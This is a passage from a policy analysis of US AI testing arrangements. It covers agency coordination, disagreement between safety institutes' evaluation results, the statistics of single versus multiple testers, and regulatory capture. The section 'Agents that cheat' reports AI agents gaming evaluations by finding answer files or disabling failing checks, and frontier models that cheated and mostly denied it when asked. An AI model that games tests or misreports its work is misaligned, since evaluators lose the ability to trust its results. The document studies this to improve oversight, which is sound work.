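Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, companies would earn relief from state rules by working through the single federal contact point. It's reasonable to suspect that this relief was the main attraction, though OpenAI's 2026 blueprint fits that suspicion less well. In the blueprint, OpenAI accepted mandatory evaluations, annual independent audits, and enforceable consequences for companies that failed to meet their safety obligations. It also opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability. It still wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place.

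The order of those steps matters a lot because Congress can override state law with one sentence, while evaluation methods and a supply of qualified assessors may take years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress overrides state law first, there could be a period when the state rules are gone and nothing has replaced them. Companies would face fewer conflicting demands during that period, but only because the state rules had been removed.

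Some senators want to make the rules more predictable through legislation. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they called for a public and durable legal framework that companies and their customers can understand. Companies that can read the criteria have less need for an office to explain them. Companies outside the White House's framework can't do this because the framework is secret.

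### How agencies coordinate without merging

Overlapping agencies are normal in American government. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites an estimate by Farhang and Yaver that the average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, gave three reasons to expect little from the obvious remedy of merging them. Congress rarely merges agencies, because committees, officials and interest groups defend the existing arrangement. A president can't carry out a large reorganisation alone. A merger may also just move the disagreement inside the new agency. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed the work of more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001, and disputes over who handled drug trafficking continued inside and around it.

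Freeman and Rossi preferred tools that leave the agencies separate. The mildest is consultation, which comes in several strengths. Under the federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency "may consult" other agencies. Under the Endangered Species Act, agencies must consult the wildlife services, and ignoring the advice can expose them to penalties. The strongest form requires a second agency to agree. By that measure, NIST's consulting role under the June 2026 order is fairly weak.

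Agencies can also sign agreements with one another, as nine did for new electricity transmission lines. They named a lead agency and kept one shared environmental record. Previously, a company had gone through one review after another. A good contact point for AI would work in a similar way. The agreement required the agencies to change their own procedures as well as where companies sent their applications.

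The most ambitious tool is joint policymaking, and Freeman and Rossi's main example involves cars. In 2009 manufacturers faced three sets of standards: fuel economy in miles per gallon from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, greenhouse gases in grams per mile from the Environmental Protection Agency, and California's own greenhouse gas limits, which thirteen other states had adopted. Only one of the two federal agencies had the legal power to let a manufacturer pay a fine instead of complying.

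At President Obama's urging, the two federal agencies wrote one rule together. Their staff often met daily and formed joint technical teams. They agreed on the same test procedures and reporting requirements, and found another way to comply for small manufacturers that had relied on paying fines. California agreed to treat compliance with the federal rule as meeting its own. Manufacturers could then build one national fleet, although they still had two federal regulators and neither had become the contact point for the other. Each agency kept its own computer model for estimating costs, but both models used common inputs.

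This is strong evidence that companies can get compatible demands without a single contact, but it was an unusual case. Joint rules made up 139 of the 3,572 federal rules in 2010, or about 4%. Both agencies could compel the manufacturers, who had also promised not to challenge the rule in court. AI testing in the United States is voluntary, so agencies have no binding rule to write together. The daily technical work is easier to copy, since two agencies need no new legal power to agree on a test procedure. Their results might still not match, which is a separate measurement problem.

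Coordination has drawbacks too. It takes up staff time at the start, though Freeman and Rossi think it often saves more later. When agencies seriously disagree, someone has to make the final decision. Agencies often don't publish their agreements with each other. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, adds that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can make it less clear who is accountable and weaken the president's control over the agencies. Some companies may privately prefer a lack of coordination, because they can take a request to whichever agency is friendliest.

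The tools have still attracted official support. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, based a recommendation on Freeman and Rossi's study. In the AI case, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in June 2026 to let CAISI continue its work "in conjunction with" other agencies. In his letter, Budd praises the NSA's cyber expertise and CAISI's ties with the AI companies, treats the two as complements, and doesn't ask for either agency to be the only contact point (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

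### A British trial of one front desk

The closest thing to a direct trial took place in Britain, where the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial services cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Consultants had found that innovators wanted a single point of contact for questions that crossed regulators' boundaries. The four regulators provided one, the AI and Digital Hub, for a year from April 2024. DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) describes what happened.

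A company could ask for free, informal advice if it had an innovative digital or AI product of public benefit and a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators. A lead regulator drafted the answer with policy and legal specialists from the others, and every regulator involved had to approve it. Directors from all four met every two weeks to settle problems.

The Hub received 30 applications, mostly from small or very small businesses. It gave full answers to nine and partial help to another 11. The target was eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. Some of the delay came from vague questions, scheduling and guidance that the regulators were still writing, and some came from differences in the regulators' sign-off procedures. The regulators also differed in how much risk they would accept and found it hard to agree on wording. The DRCF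 admits that its answers were never fully cohesive.

The hub gave the company one contact where it might have had four, but the company still needed up to four approvals and had to wait for the slowest. The process improved when the regulators began showing one another early drafts, which let them find disagreements sooner.

An independent evaluation of the pilot by the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services was fairly positive. Users reported that they understood the rules better, felt more confident and saved time and money, and one company made Britain a priority market after receiving advice. The regulators also got better at working together. The evaluators relied on interviews, documents and feedback, so they couldn't establish how the same companies would have fared if they had asked each regulator separately. The pilot cost £1.27 million, or about £63,000 for each organisation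 helped. That includes setup and advertising, so a permanent service might cost less per case.

The Hub gave advice but did no testing. Its users were mostly small firms that didn't always know what to ask or whom. OpenAI and Google don't have that difficulty, so they would gain less from a single contact point than from agencies settling their differences beforehand. A small developer with its first powerful model might gain a lot from both.

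The evaluators recommended keeping the Hub, with a modest expansion and some new services. After the pilot ended, the DRCF chose a mixed model that still offers informal advice but puts more weight on webinars and "regulatory sprints" on particular themes. The regulators can work out a common position once and share it with many companies, instead of negotiating a joint answer for each one.

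## Would one tester make test results more reliable?

Two agencies can use the same test and still get different scores if they set it up differently. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That is 21 points below Astra's score on the adapted setup and about 9 points above its score on the standard one.

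Both Astra scores are valid. The 100% better shows what the model can do when somebody sets it up well, which matters to a tester looking for dangerous abilities. The 70.3% is the fairer number to compare with a rival's score.

Competent testers can differ on at least six choices:

- how they phrase the prompt, and whether it includes worked examples
- which tools the model gets, such as a web browser or a command line
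- how many attempts it gets at each task
- how long it may work and how much computing it may use
- who or what grades the answers
- which version of the model they test

Testers who work before a release often get an unfinished version of the model. In their report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. (US AISI was the American centre's name at the time.) The testers adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, and they made no claims about how other versions would perform.

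A tester can also get a faulty copy of the right version. The host may have compressed the model to save memory, or made a mistake in its settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to compare their first results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large gaps. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty copy, but a tester who keeps adjusting the setup until the result matches the developer's no longer provides much of an independent check.

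### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see how far their results would agree. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this pilot. The institutes picked public tests that were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to learn about their own methods.

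One test used grade-school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples first and had it reason step by step. The American institute got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The standard deviation of the three scores, a measure of their spread, fell from about 3.4 points to 0.9.

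If Singapore had been the only tester, a score of 89.9% would have looked respectable, and nobody would have had much reason to look for a bug.

The second test measured reading comprehension and included questions that the text didn't answer. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent time tuning its instructions to the test, and got 82.7. The scores differed by up to 9.4 points. The institutes reported no bug this time, but they had chosen different prompts on purpose.

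The British and American teams reported error margins of only 0.3 or 0.4 points for their scores. Those margins evidently didn't account for the choice of prompt, so a reader who saw just one score would have been far too confident in it.

Only the American institute ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute wrote its reasoning examples in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused some of the gap. The suggestion to write examples in each language came from a discussion with other members of the network.

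### The arithmetic of one tester and two

Suppose many testers each test the same model once. Their scores vary for two reasons, and if the two are independent, the variances add up. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

variance between testers' results = variance within a tester + variance between testers

The variance within a tester is how much one tester's results would vary if they repeated the test with new, similar tasks and changed nothing else. The variance between testers, on the right-hand side, comes from differences in their prompts, tools, grading and so on.

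If a model solves half the tasks in a 200-task test, the standard deviation of its score within one tester is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If scores also vary between testers with a standard deviation of 8 points, a single score has a standard deviation of √(3.5² + 8²), or about 8.7 points.

Now compare two models that both solve about half the tasks:

- If each model has a different tester, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × (3.5² + 8²)), or about 12 points.
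- If one tester does both, it is √(2 × 3.5²), or about 5 points.

The 8 points drop out of the second calculation because a single tester's bias moves both scores by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If one model is really 10 points better and the errors follow a bell curve, two testers scoring one model each would rank the models in the wrong order about 21% of the time, compared with about 2% for a single tester scoring both.

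Lengthening the test to 2,000 tasks lowers the two testers' figure only from 12 points to 11, because extra tasks don't reduce the differences between the testers' choices. The same change lowers the single tester's figure from 5 points to 1.6.

The 8 points are an assumption, perhaps a pessimistic one. The three reading scores from the 2024 pilot have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Using that figure instead gives about 8 points for two testers and 5 for one. Three scores are too few for a good estimate, but a single tester still does better.

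A single tester doesn't make the level of a score more accurate, though. The classified threshold in the June 2026 executive order concerns whether a model is above a line, not whether it beats a rival. If the only tester's setup understates every model's score by 8 points, dangerous models could keep falling below the line while the rankings look steady. Several testers would at least notice that they disagreed. If four of them each ran their own 200 tasks, their average would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, half that of a single score.

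The 5-point figure also depends on the tester's bias being the same for both models. If half of the variance between testers were specific to the model, the single tester's figure would rise to about 9 points while the two testers' figure stayed at 12, so using a single tester would lose most of its advantage.

### The American and British tests of 2024

A tester's bias may well differ from one model to another. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The test covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. In many of the tasks, the model worked as an agent with tools.

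The staff had tuned those agents to work particularly well with Anthropic's models because they wanted to see whether the new model had a large lead on tasks that could cause harm. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that this tuning may have produced arbitrary differences from the OpenAI models they used for comparison. The tuning was a reasonable precaution in a safety test, but it made the bias depend on whose model was being tested.

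In their joint testing, the institutes discussed methods and findings, but each ran its own tests rather than repeating the other's. Their cyber results for o1 that December looked different. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges and gave each model ten attempts. The o1 model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best other model. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On the tasks at its "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%.

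So o1 was ahead in the American tests and behind in the British ones. These results don't really contradict each other, because the British institute considered the gap it found within the margin of error, and the American lead came largely from three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. But someone who read only the American half of the report would get a different impression of o1 than someone who read only the British half.

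The machine learning scores were even further apart, at 48% from the American institute and 2% from the British. The American scale ran from a simple starting solution (0%) to the best human result (100%), and a model earned partial credit for any improvement. The British institute counted an attempt as a success only if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and its tasks included one that takes an expert about six hours. With a single tester, readers would not have been given two percentages that look comparable but are based on different tasks and scoring rules.

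The joint tests probably covered more than either institute could have covered alone in the short time before release. They are weak evidence of how much testers disagree, because different testers used different tasks. The o1 report states that its error bars don't account for how the results might change with a different agent design.

### Languages, agents and graders

The network then ran two larger exercises without the United States. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

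The third was the 2025 exercise on agents, for which Kenyan researchers wrote fraud tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. The first used 156 tasks in each of nine languages to measure how safely two models handled fraud and sensitive information. The participating institutes graded the results in the languages they knew. Two other models graded the same results, so the institutes could check the AI grades against the human ones.

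One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked that as a failure, but some AI graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both AI graders were stricter than people, so a tester couldn't correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed number of points.

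The human graders didn't always agree with one another either. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send a doctor personal data that identifies the patient. A single tester could settle such questions once and apply the answer to every model. That would make the grading more uniform, but the tester's answer could still be wrong. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a later exercise that examined these disagreements further with more realistic tasks.

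In the second strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models through two sets of hacking challenges. They started from the same settings and changed one setting at a time. This is probably the best evidence on which choices matter, and many of them mattered less than the pilot might suggest. The choice of test had the biggest effect. New prompts and removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), barely improved the results.

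Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did matter, but mainly for one of the two models. On one set of challenges, that model's average score fell by about 39% as the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but its detailed analysis is clear.) A tester who used a high temperature for both would have handicapped one of them, so here too the bias wouldn't cancel out.

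Seah and colleagues also found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Three institutes using the same faulty task would all get the same wrong result, so adding testers helps only if they don't share all their materials. These institutes did share some. One set of challenges ran on code written by the American centre, which hadn't joined the exercise.

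The results may not apply to the strongest models. Both models tested were open and solved few of the harder challenges, and a more capable model might make much better use of extra time or tools.

By 2026 the American and British institutes were both measuring how far open models trail the leading closed ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both findings could be right, because the American figure combined five subjects and the British one covered only cyber. In a news story, though, the two figures would look like a disagreement.

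In July 2026 the two institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. A week after the model's release, they published a single joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capabilities.

### Agents that cheat

An agent with powerful tools can sometimes get the right answer without doing the task, and the grading program then records a success. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives examples of agents looking up the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or switching off the checks that their code is failing.

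Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that the American centre, like other evaluators, had found agents using their tools to cheat. They warn that spot checks can miss cheating because it may be rare and the transcripts are long. Staff at the centre built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. In Britain, Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models UK AISI checked on cyber tasks had cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

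Cheating can undo the main advantage of a single tester. If one model passes 10 of 200 tasks only by cheating, its score rises by 5 points, which is as large as the standard deviation in the one-tester comparison above. A model that doesn't cheat gets no such increase, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove the error.

On the other hand, a central tester has a large archive. The centre could search its own records with a new tool and reconsider old scores, whereas ten small testers would each have had to keep their transcripts and find the time to search them. But a central tester still has to think of looking, and an outsider with a different test may be the first to notice a suspiciously high score.

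Testers also need to agree on what counts as cheating. Looking something up online is allowed in some tests and a violation in others. Hamin and Edelman want evaluators to standardise what an agent may and may not do in each test. Without such rules, two testers could give the same transcript different scores.

### Could shared methods do the same job?

Testers who follow the same procedure should get more similar results, so written guidance could provide some of the consistency of a single tester. NIST's draft AI 800-2, the January 2026 guidance on automated tests, explains to technical staff how to choose a test, run it, and analyse and report the results. It draws on the centre's experience of testing models with American companies. The international network has since built on the draft for its own guidance, which passes some of the centre's methods on to testers outside the centre.

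The network advises testers to keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. Otherwise a tester may adjust the prompt until it suits those particular tasks, and overstate what the model can do. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score, though it notes that a very large test doesn't need such a large tuning set. On a 200-task test, that leaves 40 to 60 tasks for the score, and the standard deviation within a tester rises from 3.5 points to between 6 and 8. Small testers with small tests would have to choose between a score that may be too high and one that varies more.

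NIST's AI 800-3 applies a family of statistical models to the results of 22 frontier AI models on three common tests. The method separates the sources of variation in a score and estimates how hard each question is. It often gives more precise estimates of uncertainty than the usual techniques. If several testers pooled their results, the same kind of analysis could in principle estimate how much scores vary between testers, and replace the assumed 8 points with a measured figure.

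Not all of NIST's guidance is meant to make tests uniform. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, helps organisations design assessments around their own goals. A hospital and a bank should probably test different things, but then their results won't be comparable. The centre is still writing methods for harder kinds of test. It is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about uplift evaluations, which measure how much AI helps people do something they would otherwise find difficult, according to NIST.

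All of this guidance is voluntary, and a tester can follow every step and still have a bug like Singapore's. Other fields catch such errors by having laboratories test identical samples and compare results.

UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately, partly to reduce the risk that models had already seen them in training. NIST withholds the data in its AI Technology Evaluation for the same reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* presents that program as a more rigorous alternative to public tests. It is easier to keep a test secret within one institution, which is an argument for a single tester. But nobody outside that institution can repeat a secret test, so its errors are harder to find.

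Logs would partly solve this problem, because a second expert can check a result by reading the full record of what the model did. Staff from the American and British institutes worked on a common procedure for this, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that there is still no standard approach. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers and test designers should release their logs by default. It says many are likely to object that logs expose trade secrets, private data or the test questions, and proposes redaction and restricted access. A second institute could then read the centre's logs under the same confidentiality terms as the centre, and might catch a faulty answer-reading program without asking the company for another week of access to its model.

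## Does one contact point make it easier for industry to capture the tester?

A test result can also be wrong because the tester had a reason to go easy on the company. A second institute that reads the logs might notice if it doesn't have the same reason. Economists have studied this problem for half a century and disagree about whether splitting the work among several bodies helps.

### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

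Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply to industries in return for votes and money. An industry may want the state to use its power over people to pay subsidies, keep out new rivals, fix prices or hold back substitutes, such as margarine in the case of butter makers.

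The public usually loses this contest because each person has so little at stake. Suppose weak testing saves each of five AI developers $100 million a year and costs each of 300 million people $2 in expected harm. The developers gain $500 million and the public loses $600 million, for a net loss of $100 million. But each developer has enough at stake to justify a team of lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an evening reading about AI evaluations to save $2. Stigler also thought it plausible that more concentrated industries can put more into such campaigns.

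Frontier AI fits this description rather well, since the centre has announced testing agreements with only five developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists two more conditions that make capture more likely, fast innovation and a wide gap between what companies and officials know, and frontier AI meets both.

Stigler's own evidence gave his thesis limited support. He studied American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, so that trucks were less of a threat to the railways. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out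 that states with long rail hauls may also have been sparsely populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there. An official who cared only about the public might have set much the same limits. They add that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of the article, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that industries hold on to regulation that protects them.

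### What somebody would have to prove

People use "capture" loosely. Carpenter and Moss (2013), who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, observe that it is a common explanation whenever markets or regulations disappoint. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) draw on Carpenter and others to define it more strictly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because industry influenced the policymakers. By that definition, a regulator isn't captured if it fails through its own incompetence or if it takes good advice from a company.

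Anyone who claims that a company captured a tester therefore has to say what a tester serving the public would have done, and show that the company tried to make the tester act differently and succeeded. Showing that the company liked the result isn't enough.

Capture also comes in degrees. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when the regulation does more harm than good, and weak when it still helps but less than it could. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. An AI tester that softens one awkward finding in ten and reports the other nine is still well worth having, but one that passes everything could be worse than no tester if its reports make customers and officials less careful.

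### Three testers and one bad finding

Suppose hiding a bad finding is worth 10 units to a company, and influencing a tester takes 4. Those 4 units could represent a bribe, a lobbying campaign, or the trouble that follows when a company cuts off a tester's access.

With one tester, the company spends 4 to gain 10, so it comes out 6 ahead. If three testers all examine the model and each can publish, the company has to influence all three. That costs 12, which is more than the secret is worth, so the company doesn't try.

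If the company can choose which of the three testers tests its model, it needs to influence only that one, and the cost falls back to 4. The cost may even fall to nothing if the testers depend on fees and a harsh one loses customers, because they then have a reason to be lenient without being asked.

So the number of testers matters less than whether they check each other's work or compete for the same clients. If they check each other, the number of testers needed for deterrence must exceed the value of the secret divided by the cost of influencing one tester. Here that is 10 / 4 = 2.5, so it takes three testers. A secret worth 15 would take four. Some secrets about a frontier model might be worth far more, for instance if a bad finding would delay a major release.

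The case for several testers also depends on all of them finding the problem. Suppose each finds it half the time, independently, and the company approaches only those who did. Silencing two testers costs 8, which is still worthwhile for the company, so the finding gets out only when all three testers make it, or one time in eight. If each tester finds the problem nine times in ten, it gets out about 73% of the time. Several testers with shallow access are therefore weak protection, and better access or shared logs would help as much as extra testers.

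The costs also don't always add up to 12, because a company that restricts access for every outside tester at once influences all three with one decision. Testers can also be influenced together when they depend on one funder, or when their staff all hope to work for the same few companies.

Formal theory supports some of this. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who pursue their own interests and may strike private deals with the firm they oversee. They found that splitting tasks and information among several regulators can make such deals harder and leave society better off. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that the deals work less well because each regulator bargains with only part of the information about the firm. The result depends on the form of the deals, and applies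 when each regulator makes an offer that the firm would accept whatever its type, for instance whether its costs are high or low.

Hiriart and colleagues then built a model closer to safety testing, in which one official inspects a firm before an accident and somebody investigates afterwards. If the same body does both, the firm has more chances to pay it off and can split a bribe into smaller payments, which are easier to conceal. For example, if the cost of concealing a payment is the square of its size, one payment of 4 costs 16 to conceal, while two payments of 2 cost 8 in total. With separate bodies, the inspector also has to worry that the investigator will uncover the deal. The model therefore supports separating the two roles, and Hiriart and colleagues were doubtful about the US Department of Energy's decision to merge its office for safety guidance with its office for safety oversight.

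Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither the centre nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents. The American arrangement thus provides for testing before release, but neither office can require the information a later investigation would need.

In other models, dividing the work among several officials makes corruption worse. Hiriart and colleagues cite work by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials control the same firm and each sets a bribe without regard to the others, so the firm ends up paying too much in bribes. Hiriart and colleagues reply that this model treats the amount at stake as fixed and leaves out what a government could do in response. That seems fair for a country with working courts, but the result is a useful warning that adding officials also adds people who could be corrupted.

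All these models simplify heavily, and they mostly concern bribes or something similar. They show that separation can help under stated conditions, but not how much it would help an AI tester.

The United States has both of the cases in the example. The centre and the National Security Agency can both test a model's hacking ability, so each could catch a lenient result from the other if they shared results. Under the September 2026 accord, each of the six companies hires its own external auditor, which is the case where influence costs 4 or less. This is not evidence that any auditor has been lenient, and the deadline for hiring them hasn't passed yet.

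### What gives developers a hold over a tester

The centre's agreements are voluntary, so a company can end them. It can also keep the agreement but give the tester less access, which is harder for outsiders to notice. Mehta proposes multiplying a tester's hours by two weights, one for independence and one for access. Full access to the model's internals gets an access weight of 1.0, permission to train it further gets 0.7, and the ordinary public interface gets 0.2. A fully independent tester who spends 100 hours on the ordinary interface would get credit for 20. Mehta says the weights are placeholders, but they show how a company could make a test much weaker by restricting access, without asking the tester to change the report.

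Testers get uneven access and feel pressure to protect it, but neither fact shows that a company has cut a tester's access as punishment for an unfavorable report.

Testers also depend on the companies for information. Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control, concluded that many of the most telling records, such as internal usage logs, are in private hands. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details because they know more of them, and compared it to debating strategy with the military. Companies would have the same advantage in arguments over testing, which is almost entirely technical. If a company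 attributes an alarming result to a faulty setup, the tester may need the company's own data to check. Such explanations will sometimes be true, as the bugs in past joint tests show.

Industry may also gain influence when people move between government and AI companies. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from European rules. These cases involve lawmakers and ministers, and Wei and colleagues don't count moves between testers and developers. Some interviewees thought such moves weren't yet a major issue, while others expected more of them once there were rules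 to interpret.

An evaluator who hopes to work at a developer next year could favor it simply by writing a slightly gentler summary, perhaps without realizing it. Yet a public tester can hardly avoid hiring from developers, because many of the people who understand frontier models work there. Wei and colleagues accept this trade-off and suggest both stricter limits on jobs after government service and better pay and working conditions to make people stay.

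The short client list probably matters most. If one of five developers leaves, the centre loses a fifth of its announced partners, and perhaps the one with the most capable model. A laboratory with 500 customers can lose an angry one with little harm. But when there is only one government tester, developers also depend on it. A developer that wants government expertise on weapons or classified threats can't go to a friendlier office for it. Several government testers with the same expertise would give the company that choice, unless they all insisted on testing the model.

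### What researchers have found so far

The study by Wei and colleagues is still the fullest account of how AI companies try to influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, four of them in the EU and Britain, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which channels of influence mattered and coded the answers.

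| Channel | Interviews that called it important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling what information gets out | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which is the motive in Stigler's classic account of capture. One of those three thought new barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. This suggests that a tester should watch more for tests that are too easy, too narrow or too late than for tests designed to keep small rivals out.

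No interviewee said that companies were currently seeking capture through the structure of government bodies. This finding bears directly on contact points, but it predates OpenAI's request for a "front door" by about a year. That request is the clearest documented case of a developer seeking to shape the testing arrangement itself. It does not meet the stricter definition of capture, because nobody has shown that it led to the centre's designation or that the public is worse off with a central testing office than without one.

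The sample was small and not random, and people who study industry influence may be quick to see it. Wei and colleagues also collected some figures that don't depend on anyone's impressions. In 2023, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, and 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members took were with industry. These figures measure access, not how often a meeting changed anything.

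Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the AI hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach also traces how their accounts of what AI is and does served as arguments for particular kinds of governance. If the same companies help define which dangers are worth testing for, they could influence a tester before it tests anything.

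Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much harsher verdict in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles from around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or disputed reading of existing laws. The list is a useful catalogue of methods, but many of the 249 instances may be attempts at influence, or just opinions, because an executive can tell a newspaper that regulation stifles innovation without any official acting on it. The articles also date from times when lobbying was probably most intense.

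*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract every source they cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. University comments cited about eight times as much research as business comments. These results are some evidence against a worry in the capture literature that companies overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match.

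Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments *alone* let companies capture regulators through information. That is reasonable, but a citation count misses some of what companies know, because a developer can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

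Public comments may also be the least promising place to look for industry influence, because everybody can see who said what. Tran and colleagues note that industry has big advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Nobody could repeat their study on the August 2026 testing framework, because the White House hasn't published a docket of the comments that developers made on the draft. Industry's role in shaping the terms of testing is documented, but the public has no way to find out what the companies changed.

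All four studies are about policy, and none examines whether a tester altered, delayed or dropped a finding to please a developer, which is what capture of a testing centre would mean in practice. A researcher could look for signs of capture by comparing the centre's reports on unreleased American models, which it needs permission to test, with its reports on open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it can download without asking anyone. If the reports on the American models were consistently less detailed or milder in language, the difference would need explaining. Confidentiality and the centre's assignment to track Chinese competition would explain some of it, so the comparison would have to allow for both.

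### Is one body easier to watch and pay for?

One well-funded tester may be harder to influence than several poorly funded ones. In the example, suppose a tester with secure funding, its own computers and well-paid staff costs 11 to influence. The company won't try, because the secret is worth only 10. If the same budget is split among three testers that each cost 3 to influence, the company can influence all of them for 9 and still gain 1.

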